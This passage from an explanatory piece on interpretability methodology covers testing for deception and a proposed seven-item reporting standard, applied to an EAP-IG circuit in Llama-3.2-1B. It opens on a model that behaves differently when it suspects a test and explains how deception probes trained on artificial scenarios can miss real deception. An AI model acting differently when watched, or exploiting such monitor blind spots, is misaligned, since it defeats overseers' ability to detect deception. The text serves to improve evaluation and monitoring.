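while its rate in ordinary use, where it suspects nothing, is 5%. Running more tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 1%, with a narrow confidence interval that excludes the right answer.

Probes can have the same problem. If all of a probe's training examples of deception come from artificial scenarios, the probe may learn to detect artificial scenarios. It would then do very well on similar tests but badly on real conversations. Developers can reduce the risk by building tests from real conversations and checking a random sample of actual use, although someone still has to recognise the deception in that sample.

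### A short reporting standard

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state what they are explaining and which kinds of explanation they considered. It also asks them to report how well the best explanation fits, how uncertain it is, how it compares with a random control and whether others fit equally well. Chemists' experience suggests also reporting the method's cost and how large an error the user's decision can tolerate. A user has to choose this tolerance, $\eta$, before calculating Pernot and Savin's $C(\eta)$, the probability of an acceptable result.

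The following table combines these ideas in seven items and applies them to one published result, the 16-connection circuit for the year task:

| Item | What to report | The 16-connection circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The behaviour, and whether the claim is about information, cause or mechanism | Which connections does the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B use to complete a later year? |
| Method and cost | Settings, computing time and human work | EAP-IG with replacements from the paired prompt; about five times the computing of EAP |
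| Validated range | Models and prompts on which someone has checked the method | Exact effects of single connections measured only in GPT-2 small |
| Error distribution | Typical and large errors, and which cases they come from | A different answer from the model's on 20% of prompts; a breakdown by type of prompt would show where |
| Second method | Results with other settings or another method, and with a random control | Five of six other settings give errors of 19 or 20%, in one case with at most three of the same connections; needs random circuits of the same size |
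| Misses | An exact check on a random sample of what the method left out | Needs exact patching of some discarded connections |
| Tolerance | The largest error that would leave the decision unchanged | Depends on the use; 20% may be acceptable for a first hypothesis but not for a safety claim |

Given the entry, a careful researcher could say that EAP-IG, with these settings, found 16 connections that reproduce Llama's answer on 80% of the prompts. Saying "Llama uses these 16 connections to compare years" would go beyond the evidence, because other small circuits do about as well with mostly different connections. Even the narrower claim would mean little if random circuits of the same size did equally well.

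Most of the work of filling in the table is computing. Méloux and colleagues have already run the resampling and the alternative settings, and 20 random circuits would need only ordinary runs of a small model. For a large model, the exact check on discarded connections is likely to be the most demanding item. A developer might reasonably leave it out of an exploratory study, but that would be hard to justify in a safety case, where a missed connection could be important.

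The person making the decision has to set the tolerance, and it should be recorded before the results are known. A developer who uses a probe to pick conversations for human review can accept far more false alarms than one who uses it to block users automatically. If researchers choose the tolerance afterwards, they can always set it just above the error they found.
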